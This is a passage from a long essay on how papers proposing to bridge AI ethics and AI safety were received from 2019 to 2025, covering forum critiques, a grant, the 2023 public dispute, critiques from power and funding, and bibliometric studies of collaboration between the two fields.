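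Papers in a new and very small literature normally cite each other this much. An author writing about the divide in 2020 had few other papers to cite and would have looked careless for leaving one out. The six citations therefore don't show whether the argument reached researchers who were not already interested in reconciliation.

### Readers outside the group

Of the ethics organisations, MAIEI most clearly welcomed Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. A few months after they presented it, MAIEI summarised their main points and praised them for providing "concrete language and tools" for researchers to discuss one another's work.

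MAIEI compared the paper to a framework "in a similar vein" that it already used in public consultations, including work that contributed to the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles. It did not say that it had changed anything because of the paper. The citation's function is support, because the paper put into words something MAIEI believed it was already doing. That is encouraging for Prunkl and Whittlestone, who hoped that people on the ethics side would find their terms useful, but one approving summary cannot show that ethics researchers used the four dimensions in their own work.

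The argument could also spread without credit to any particular paper. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) includes a summary of Stix and Maas's paper that mentions "increasing calls for greater reconciliation" between the communities. The summary names none of those calls, although the bridging papers fit the description. It also calls the whole field the "AI ethics and society" research space, the phrase Prunkl and Whittlestone had used, and makes their central argument that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps. The phrase could equally have come from the name of the AIES conference, and Stix and Maas could have reached the same view independently. Still, a reader of the summary would have learned the argument without learning who had made it in 2020, and a citation index would not have recorded any influence.

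Among the five articles on the Springer Nature list, only *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, by Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, has a title about the dispute. The others concern hype, responsible AI, public attitudes to military AI and the adoption of AI by businesses. They may have cited the piece, a two-page comment in a Nature journal, as a convenient reference for the range of concerns about AI. If so, some of its citations came from people with no part in the dispute, and a higher total would be little help in understanding relations between AI ethics and AI safety. However, titles are weak evidence of why an author cited something, and an article on hype could discuss long-term fears at length.

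None of the citations described here contains open criticism of a bridging paper, but such criticism is rare in general. At the 3 to 4% rate found in two of the studies described earlier, only about one of the 28 works that cite Baum's 2018 paper in Crossref would criticise it.

There is one sign that technical safety researchers encountered the argument. Baum thanked a seminar audience at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading safety research group, for comments on *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*. Some of the center's researchers probably heard his case for a shared interest in medium-term AI before he published it. Citation indexes don't record seminar discussions, so evidence that any of these researchers later changed their minds or plans would have to come from elsewhere.

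## 2020–2022: Readers on forums and in policy institutes

Readers close to AI safety responded to the bridging papers mainly in forum posts, comments and a grant report, which citation indexes normally miss. Several thought the papers made long-term risks look too much like present-day problems. An AI ethics institute responded more favorably. At other research institutes, most of the attention came from the authors' colleagues.

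### Two readings of Prunkl and Whittlestone

In 2020 an EA Forum member posted a summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper with his own comments. He found their four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity) the most valuable part. He agreed that each was a matter of degree, and that researchers should therefore study advances well short of human-level AI. He also strongly supported their request that people state their assumptions, which was close to the aim of some of his own work.

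He was less convinced by their examples of neglected questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked whether injustices caused by current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, and how data-hungry applications might eventually affect privacy norms. He couldn't see how either effect would last long enough to matter to him. By "very long-lasting" he meant at least centuries, and perhaps millions of years, while he suspected they meant decades or a century or two. In that case, he would not be very concerned if few people studied these questions. But he had spent little time on the subject and allowed that he might have missed a mechanism.

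The paper was meant to reveal disagreements like this one. Under the old labels, he and the authors could all have said they cared about the long term without noticing that they meant different things. Discussing impacts separately from capabilities made the difference visible, but it gave him no reason to change his priorities. It also exposed a gap in the scheme, because the impacts scale runs from immediate effects to those "much further into the future" without specifying how far.

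He also disliked "AI ethics and society" as a name for everyone trying to make AI safe and beneficial, because it didn't seem to cover technical safety work. He preferred "AI safety and governance" or "AI alignment". An ethics researcher could make the same complaint about those names, since neither suggests work on discrimination or justice. Even people who wanted a single community might have struggled to agree on a name.

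A smaller disagreement was about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone had written that someone who prioritizes the worst off would probably work on fairness or social justice. He replied that the same person might work on preventing human extinction instead, for example if they gave full weight to future people and thought death was worse than the harms that fairness research addresses. He meant this as a correction, but it also supports the paper's view that people's priorities don't divide neatly into two camps.

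The post received no comments, but it linked to a summary and commentary by Rohin Shah, a technical safety researcher, so at least one person in that field had read the paper closely enough to write about it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), posted on 9 March, about a month after the AIES conference, was far more enthusiastic. The institute called the paper "much needed" and the divide "artificial". It was mainly concerned that each group's simplistic view of the other's work made it harder to find relevant research and to collaborate. It hoped a shared vocabulary would help.

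The institute seems to have readily accepted the idea that the forum reader found least persuasive. When it explained what "long-term" covered, it included effects on race relations and power dynamics, alongside international security. People who study social harms are used to the idea that injustice can last for generations, but the forum reader wanted a reason to think that a biased algorithm could still matter centuries from now.

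The institute raised no objections, but its summary was only a short introduction to the paper, so the lack of objections is weak evidence of what ethics researchers would have criticised. The institute's June 2020 report, one of the nine citing works identified earlier, used some of the same wording as the summary, so the two publications are better treated as one reading of the paper than as two independent endorsements.

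### Whether common ground hides differences

The harshest response to a bridging paper came from Oliver Habryka, before Prunkl and Whittlestone published theirs. Habryka worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism. Because the fund was considering a grant to Whittlestone, he looked into the Leverhulme Centre, where she worked, and reviewed Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's piece as an example of the thinking there. His critique appeared in the fund's report on that round of grants, *August 2019* (2019).

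Habryka objected most strongly to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's definition of long-term concerns, which included widespread job losses, AI that escapes human control, and questions about humanity's place among intelligent machines. According to Habryka, all their concrete examples were about job losses, which he considered closer to a medium-term issue. Max Tegmark, whom they cited on long-term concerns, had classed unemployment as short-term. It is easy to show that near-term and long-term issues overlap if the long term includes job losses, but much harder to show that work on such issues would help with the risks that worried Bostrom. Habryka thought the piece was more likely to mislead readers than inform them.

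He also worried that linking extreme risks to unemployment, already a politically divisive subject, could make broad agreement on those risks harder to reach. Finally, he thought the two kinds of problem called for different kinds of thinking, and compared them to physics and architecture, which deal with many of the same objects but are not interchangeable. He saw some value in conversation between the two sides but thought Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were playing down how different the two sides were.

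His criticism of their policy examples is weaker. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had suggested that if regulators required AI decisions to be explainable, more money would go to transparent systems and less to powerful but opaque ones. Habryka replied that nobody knew how to define explainability well enough to regulate it, so a rule would either be meaningless or antagonise machine-learning researchers. That may be a good reason to oppose such a rule, but if a bad rule could turn researchers against regulation, then decisions about present AI could affect what happens later, which was Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's broader point.

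In an annual review of AI safety research, posted on LessWrong at the end of 2019, the reviewer agreed with Habryka that much of the argument depended on what counted as long-term. He found no compelling case that near-term issues had much in common with existential risk. He also suggested, more kindly, that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were trying to make the two camps into allies, whether or not they were natural ones. Habryka had likewise described the piece as a kind of diplomacy. Such diplomacy can succeed even if the argument is loose, but only if people on both sides respond to it. The review's commenters discussed other topics, chiefly the secrecy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation that had stopped publishing much of its work.

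An EA Forum commenter made a more moderate form of the objection in reply to someone who wanted people to connect issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias with long-term concerns. The commenter agreed that this made sense where the problems were really alike, as when both come from a lack of transparency. If nobody can see how a model reaches its conclusions, a court may not know whether its parole software relies on an unacceptable proxy, and developers may one day not know what a superintelligent system is trying to achieve.

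The commenter's example of a bad connection was an argument for universal basic income on the grounds that automation will lead to superintelligent robots with goals contrary to ours. People who notice the gap in the reasoning may dismiss the whole subject. Those who accept the argument may see long-term risks as larger versions of present ones and neglect problems with no present-day equivalent.

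The comment did not name a bridging paper, but the second danger applies particularly to Baum's 2018 advice to start with near-term issues, because an agenda drawn up this way might never include problems that arise only in much more capable systems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh have a partial defence, because the abstract of *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* claims only that the two sets of issues have many connections, not that they are the same. Habryka's point about definitions still stands, however.

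Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper offers the best reply. Opaque parole software and an opaque superintelligence may share a cause, but they differ in the capabilities involved, how certain the harm is and how large it could be. A researcher who describes both problems on all four of the paper's dimensions has to state these differences as well as the similarity. However, the method depends on people using the dimensions properly, and it would not ensure that anyone worked on problems without a present-day equivalent. Readers who concluded only that the two sides had a lot in common would still be open to the objection.

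### A grant for bridging research

The fund gave Whittlestone the grant despite Habryka's criticism of her centre. The $75,080 grant was the largest of the 13 in the round. It was to cover a year's salary while she researched the links between short-term and long-term AI policy and spent about 30% of her time studying technical machine learning. She planned one paper or report on short-term policy from a long-term perspective, and another on a specific problem, such as the effect of targeted political messages on democracy.

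Her application partly answered the question about mechanisms that the EA Forum reader would ask. She described two ways present AI could have lasting consequences. It could lead directly to an extreme outcome, as when automated surveillance helps establish authoritarian rule. Or it could leave society less able to handle other threats, as when disinformation makes collective decisions harder. In the second case, the original harm doesn't have to last for centuries. If disinformation weakened a government's response to a catastrophe, the catastrophe could have permanent effects even after the disinformation disappeared.

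Whittlestone thanked the fund in the EA Forum discussion of the grants and offered to discuss the criticisms. She thought poor communication might explain much of the disagreement, although there were probably some fundamental differences too. She was also considering a separate post on how useful it was to "bridge" near-term and long-term policy issues. Habryka and his LessWrong colleague Ben Pace both said they would be interested. Most of the long thread was about a different recommendation, for an organisation that taught rationality workshops.

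Her paper with Prunkl came out the following February. Its advice to explain one's assumptions and learn other people's fits her view that poor communication was part of the problem. She may have had Habryka's criticism in mind, or the work may already have been well under way. If there was a connection, the forum influenced a bridging paper, which is the reverse of what citation counts are supposed to measure.

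The grant is good evidence that at least one funder on the long-term side would pay for research on common ground, but weaker evidence that the earlier bridging papers had persuaded anyone. The researcher already wanted to do this work, and the Long-Term Future Fund said it funded her mainly because its managers trusted her judgement. She had written for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and had helped with the effective altruism conferences that Habryka organised, so there was some overlap between the forum readers and the bridging authors.

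### Institutes and their own authors

The Centre for the Governance of AI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Prunkl worked. Its web page for Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper includes the abstract but no information on how the centre's researchers used the paper. The centre also listed the paper in its 2020 annual report, with a one-sentence description about the tension between near-term and long-term risks. The same sentence mistakenly appeared beside an unrelated paper on privacy until a reader on the EA Forum pointed it out. These listings helped people find the paper, but an institute would normally list a colleague's work whether or not anyone there adopted its recommendations.

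The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ÓhÉigeartaigh's own institute, also announced his piece with Cave on its website, but this isn't evidence of whether anyone elsewhere read it.

The University of Cambridge essay on moving beyond "near-term" and "long-term" is more interesting because it develops the argument. It argues for "mid-term" research on the grounds that near-term work tends to react to harms after they become public, while long-term work is often too abstract to guide decisions now. It also suggests how present harms might last, since algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme global inequality. This answers the forum reader's doubt more fully than Prunkl and Whittlestone did, but it doesn't explain why the inequality would last for centuries.

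None of the essay's 11 references is a bridging paper, although ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote one of the works cited. The essay introduces the division into two clusters with the words "as many have pointed out" and gives no source. Its "mid-term" is close to Baum's "medium-term", but this could be a coincidence. Either way, people at Cambridge were using an idea associated with the bridging papers without citing them, so a citation index would miss the connection. But three of the five bridging authors worked there, so it is doubtful that this counts as outside influence.

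Citations in policy documents would be better evidence of outside influence than any of these web pages, but it is still unclear whether governments or international bodies cited the four papers.

Forum members sometimes recommended the papers to newcomers. When someone on the EA Forum asked about conflict between near-term and long-term work, one person recommended Baum's 2018 paper, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's piece, and Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap*, but not Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. Another participant said that Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a popular 2020 book, had made the connection clear to them, and a commenter in a separate discussion praised the book for the same reason. Some forum readers may well have learned the case for common ground from Christian without reading any of the bridging papers.

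## 2021–2025: Later calls to bridge and the public dispute of 2023

Most later authors who tried to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety started over instead of building on the bridging papers. The main exceptions were Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who cited all four papers in 2021 and developed ideas from two of them. Authors who wrote during or after the public dispute of 2023 tended to cite only Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, usually in passing. By then, prominent critics of AI safety were objecting to its funding, ideology and influence, and the bridging papers contained little that answered these objections.

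### Three later proposals

Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI when she and Maas wrote *Bridging the Gap*, which appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2021. They said they were taking up Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's call to bridge the two sets of concerns. They cited all four bridging papers as evidence that the field looked divided, and used Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions as the starting point for their own account of the practical disagreements.

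Stix and Maas used those dimensions and added two questions. The first was whether anyone can now design policies that will still matter after AI has changed greatly. The second was how long the effects of present AI problems last, which the EA Forum reader had also asked about Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples. Stix and Maas answered that present problems could leave society more vulnerable to later dangers, or lock in unhelpful ways of thinking about AI.

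Stix and Maas took their main proposal, the "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Stix and Maas wrote that these agreements had made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI, one researcher might worry that criminals will misuse a language model, and another that developers will one day openly release a far more dangerous system. Both could support stricter norms for publishing research.

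Prunkl and Whittlestone had wanted conferences and journals to host debates about underlying assumptions. Stix and Maas were willing to postpone those debates because they thought the best opportunity to shape AI policy might soon pass. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 had left people with a lasting caricature of the field. They admitted that an early agreement on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The agreement could also break down as AI changed, or produce only vague principles.

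Stix and Maas described the field as still fragmented but did not claim that the bridging papers had failed. That would have been premature, since Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper was less than a year old. Stix and Maas's own paper, *Bridging the Gap*, is the clearest case of later authors building on the bridging papers. However, Maas had commented on a draft of Baum's 2020 paper, and he and Stix thanked Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments on theirs, so the ideas had not spread far beyond the people who first wrote about them.

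John Danaher, a legal scholar whom Stix and Maas also thanked, returned to the subject with Henrik Skaug Sætra in the summer of 2023. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) complained that people in AI ethics and regulation still struggled to "think two thoughts at the same time". They cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh once, for suggesting that the two sides had common ground. They thought this approach had "some merit" but recommended one from corporate risk management instead.

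Their main tool was a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rated human extinction from runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact. They rated discrimination by existing systems as extremely likely but lower in impact. An organisation can then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Someone who thinks extinction gets too much attention could argue that it belongs elsewhere in the matrix, or that regulators have too little time to deal with everything.

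Likelihood and impact are close to "certainty" and "extremity", two of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions. Sætra and Danaher did not cite Prunkl and Whittlestone or Baum, but they did cite *Bridging the Gap*, which describes the four dimensions and could have led them to the earlier discussion. A short commentary has little room for literature, but they ended up introducing a similar distinction as if from scratch.

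A year later, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) still described hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. He opened *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the two "despise each other". Häggström thought this was exaggerated, but truer than one might wish. He cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Stix and Maas, and Sætra and Danaher, but neither Baum nor Prunkl and Whittlestone.

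Häggström credited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh with stressing the continuities between the fields, but he also cited their paper and the two later ones as examples of the "near-term" and "long-term" vocabulary he wanted everyone to abandon. Unlike Prunkl and Whittlestone, he objected to the labels because forecasts had changed, a reason that did not come from the bridging papers. A leading estimate from 2020 put transformative AI about three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were under ten years.

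Häggström concluded that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected to find them on both sides. He based this on his reading and conversations, not a systematic count, and acknowledged that his sympathies were mainly with AI safety. He wanted the two sides to unite against "accelerationists", who think that regulation and excessive caution are the greater danger. He also advised safety researchers to talk more about the danger to people already alive and less about longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

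The papers making these later calls were at least starting to cite one another. At the end of 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural*, by Bristow and his co-authors, cited Stix and Maas as well as Sætra and Danaher.

### Who invoked the bridging papers in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

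The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, promptly criticised the letter, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. A citation index would have recorded a link from the long-term side to AI ethics without showing that the cited authors had criticised the letter.

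Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied jointly through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted gig workers, artists and migrants to have a say. They named none of the bridging papers, but a short public statement would rarely include a literature review, so they may still have read them.

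The dispute widened that spring. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI by urging people to focus on present problems. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

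In July, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly wrote a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), that did cite a bridging paper. They asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. For example, if algorithms designed to be addictive were worsening a mental health crisis, society would find it harder to deal with every other threat. They cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh for this point. In October, *Nature* printed a letter from them, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Later that month, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price named Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in the text and quoted their argument that decisions made now may constrain later ones.

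Price had been academic director of both of the Cambridge centres where Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh worked, and Connelly was directing one of them, CSER, when he co-wrote the reply, so the citation came from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's own institutions. The paper played a small part in the argument. Price and Connelly's main complaint was that *Nature*'s editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. They cited the paper to defend attention to long-term risks. It also advised people worried about the long term to attend to present issues, but that advice mattered less in this dispute because the editors were already attending to them.

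Stix and Maas, Häggström, and these two pieces by Price bring the number of identified works that cite a bridging paper from nine to thirteen. All four cite Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and only Stix and Maas cite any of the other bridging papers.

In 2023, other writers also argued for addressing both near-term and long-term risks. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) made this argument in *Time*. Legal scholars writing in *Lawfare* called the choice between short-term and long-term harms false, because both strengthen the case for regulating AI from design through deployment. Articles for a general audience rarely list all their sources, so the bridging papers may have influenced these articles without being cited. But most people could also arrive at the idea of addressing both kinds of risk on their own.

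### The objection from power and funding

One criticism in 2023 was that if money and public concern go to speculative disasters, people whom AI already harms must wait, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". A bridging author could answer that some work addresses both kinds of harm. Gebru and others also objected to the people and institutions that had gained the power to define AI's risks.

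In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres traced the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. "TESCREAL" stands for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that discriminatory attitudes persist among those trying to build AGI, who concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. On this view, the safety community is part of the movement that created the danger. Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks that can be tested for safety.

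Häggström disputed this history, which he thought relied on guilt by association. He also accused Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation from Hinton so that it left out Hinton's concern about bias and discrimination. But he found some support for their account of the field in the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction and were still racing to build more powerful systems.

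Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues raised a related concern in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Because the same forums and competitions both build the community and produce its knowledge, newcomers may learn which risks matter from the people who offer them friends, prizes and careers. That could make a community slow to take outside criticism seriously, even without bad intentions.

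The bridging papers explained the split differently. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone blamed unclear terms and unstated assumptions, but none of their four dimensions for describing research covers who pays for it or who decides what to study. If a foundation built on technology wealth funded research on how an advanced model might deceive its users, the researchers could describe their project fully on all four dimensions, and a critic could accept that description and still object that a few rich donors had chosen the question.

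Baum came closer in 2018 when he grouped his "societalists" by motive, but Gebru and Torres doubted that people who claimed to be benefiting humanity were doing so. Krakovna's point about separate donors would not reassure someone worried about power either, because that person would see separate donors as part of the problem if one side's were much richer. Krakovna had also called the two groups "natural allies", but in 2023 Bender said that people focused on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

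A critic could extend the objection to the bridging papers because of where most of their authors worked and who had funded Whittlestone. These ties don't make the papers' arguments wrong, but an ethics researcher who distrusted those institutions would have had reason to distrust an invitation from them.

A defender's best reply is that people can cooperate on a particular policy without trusting each other or sharing values. Stix and Maas had designed their proposal for people who disagree deeply. Sætra and Danaher doubted that Bender, Gebru or Torres would agree on a risk matrix, but they saw a slim chance of a truce over algorithm audits or limits on military AI. Such cooperation would work best if the critics helped write the policy. If the better-funded side drafted it and then asked for the critics' support, their original complaint would still apply.

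A defender could also give up on a single community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish bridging communities and worldviews from bridging problems, in which researchers only identify problems that both fields face. They note that different priorities and funding may make it impossible to unite the communities, and that independent lines of research may be worth preserving anyway. This position is sensible, and it is closer to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's modest request than to Baum's regrouping or Prunkl and Whittlestone's single "AI ethics and society" community.

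Finally, a defender could argue that a risk may be real regardless of who funds the research, and that the feared loss of attention may not have happened. Häggström cites a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald in which AI ethics appeared to gain attention and resources after the open letters, though other causes could explain the gains. In experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that messages about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about present harms. These findings weaken the claim about distraction, but they do not address who sets research agendas or advises governments.

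### AlgorithmWatch's position in 2025

AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that investigates automated decision-making, combined several of these criticisms in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. They accepted that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they rejected the longtermist way of comparing risks.

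That method multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of preventing extinction is worth 10 billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive and outweighs any present injustice. Loi and his co-authors therefore described the two perspectives as "structurally at odds" for as long as this method dominates, because it overrides the other view by design. They also thought it left out considerations such as dignity and human rights, which are hard to quantify, and made guesses about unprecedented events look more precise than they are.

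Their criticism is strongest against arguments that rely on huge future populations. Häggström and Price could drop those arguments, since Häggström advised against using them in public and Price's comparison was with the eight billion people alive today. But a 1% risk to eight billion people is still 80 million expected deaths, so most present harms would rank lower on that measure too. AlgorithmWatch's deeper disagreement is about whether such a calculation should settle priorities, which dropping the word "longtermism" would not resolve.

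Loi and colleagues also objected to the resources behind the method. They reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme had placed a fellow with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. In their view, existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding safety research without answering for present harms.

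Yet AlgorithmWatch also argued that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make societies less able to cooperate and so to deal with existential threats. Whittlestone had made a similar point about disinformation in her 2019 grant application, to explain why people concerned with the long term should study present AI. AlgorithmWatch used its argument to claim that longtermists had overlooked a risk at least as plausible as misaligned AI, and that protecting rights and democratic institutions now was a way of preparing for the future.

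## 2022–2025: Maps of the two fields and the co-authorship study

Several groups mapped AI safety or AI ethics in these years, but of the studies described here, only Roytburg and Miller's measured how much the two fields worked together. In their data from major AI conferences, researchers wrote mostly with others in their own field, and co-authorship links between the fields were about a third as common as random pairing would produce. The separation is probably real, although their way of classifying authors exaggerates it. The evidence for their claim that a few people connect the fields is much weaker. They also pooled six years of papers starting in 2020, so their results can't show whether the fields collaborated more after the bridging papers were published.

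### Maps of one field at a time

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, studied AI safety with a map that clusters publications by how they cite one another. It searched the map for work on robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system learn what its goal should be). A map like this could show how often safety and ethics clusters cite each other, but CSET wanted to know how technical safety research had grown and which countries were active in it. Its definition of AI safety covered only technical research and left out legal, political and social work.

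CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later classified some standard AI ethics subjects as AI safety. It counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research, and the prominent clusters in its *The state of global AI safety research* included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Under this classification, a fairness researcher who writes with a robustness researcher is collaborating within one field, so their paper does not count as a link between safety and ethics.

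In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues mapped research on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend. They found five clusters, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists as agent alignment, foundational theory, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. None of these is AI ethics, though the closest is governance, which covers social and political factors in the transition to advanced AI. The clusters show how alignment research divides, but they don't measure its ties to work on fairness or accountability.

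On the ethics side, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) came closest to measuring such ties in *Four Years of FAccT*. They sorted 224 papers from the conference's first four years by topic and found that 69% dealt with fairness. Another 17% dealt with "long-term impact", a category they added after reading some of the papers. The most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation, but a safety researcher could easily have expected the label to mean something else. The EA Forum reader who discussed Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper had run into the same difference in what "long-term" means.

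Laufer and colleagues also built a citation network from FAccT papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They used an algorithm to find groups of papers with unusually many citations among themselves. The ten largest groups covered subjects such as fairness in machine learning, explainability, privacy and biased image recognition, but none was about AI safety or alignment. One would expect such a group to appear if safety researchers had cited FAccT papers heavily, or if FAccT authors had heavily cited safety papers. A smaller number of safety papers could still be inside one of the ten groups, such as explainability, and both citation databases the researchers used were incomplete.

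They also surveyed people connected with the conference. Of the 918 people they contacted, 60 took part, and 36 answered a question about which values FAccT should take up beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety was one of the 19 values respondents suggested. With so few answers, this shows only that somebody at FAccT wanted more work on it. "Safety" could also have meant something other than preventing catastrophes.

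For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues read 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021. They recorded whether each paper dealt with ethics through real applications and people or only in the abstract, and whether it discussed unequal effects on different groups. They did not measure links to AI safety. They gave "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of the hypothetical questions philosophical ethics can drift towards, and warned that abstract speculation could draw attention away from harms to actual people.

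Birhane and colleagues did find a change at AIES, where Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper. The share of AIES papers that did not mention unequal effects fell from 70% in 2018 to 34% in 2021. Over the same period, the share about concrete cases rose from 38% to 64%, despite a dip to 32% in 2020. Research at AIES therefore focused more on the present harms that concern AI ethics in the same years that the bridging authors were asking both sides to look at each other's problems. This does not show a turn away from AI safety, because Birhane and colleagues also counted purely mathematical work on fairness as abstract. A decline in abstract papers could therefore have come entirely from within AI ethics.

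### How Roytburg and Miller classified papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller posted their study as a preprint in December 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI or machine-learning conferences, five were conferences or publication series on language processing, and the other three were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

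Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a test on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. But there were many false positives, at 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each of the roughly 11,800 papers with a keyword match and decide whether its main contribution was to either field. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

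The filter seems to have removed irrelevant papers well. Dividing the remaining papers between the two fields was harder, because Roytburg and Miller did it by counting keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are classed as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using the combined keyword counts from all of that author's papers.

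Some of the keywords could have gone on either list. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" count as safety, while "transparency" counts as ethics. Yet explaining automated decisions has been part of AI ethics since FAccT began. "Hate speech" and "misinformation" also count as ethics, so someone who builds a hate-speech detector can be counted as an ethics author without having read a FAccT paper. A third of the 6,442 papers came from the language-processing venues, where such work is common. The labels therefore describe what people wrote about, and match only loosely the two communities that quarrelled in public in 2023.

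The table shows how the classification came out. The figures for authors with one paper follow from the other two rows by subtraction.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Mixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 9.5% |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 18.3% |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 9.1% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 51.0% |

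Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper from their author network, which reduced it to 4,564 people. Just over half of these were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields, which is surprising in a study that reports a "deeply insular structure".

Some of them may count as mixed only because of a single stray keyword, such as an author with ten papers on jailbreaking and one mention of "copyright". But mixed papers are too rare to easily explain the whole 51%. If each paper had the overall 9.5% chance of being mixed, an author with two papers would have about an 18% chance of having at least one mixed paper, and authors would need around seven papers each to reach 51%. Many of the mixed authors had probably written some papers on safety and others on ethics.

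### How much more often than chance authors stayed in their field

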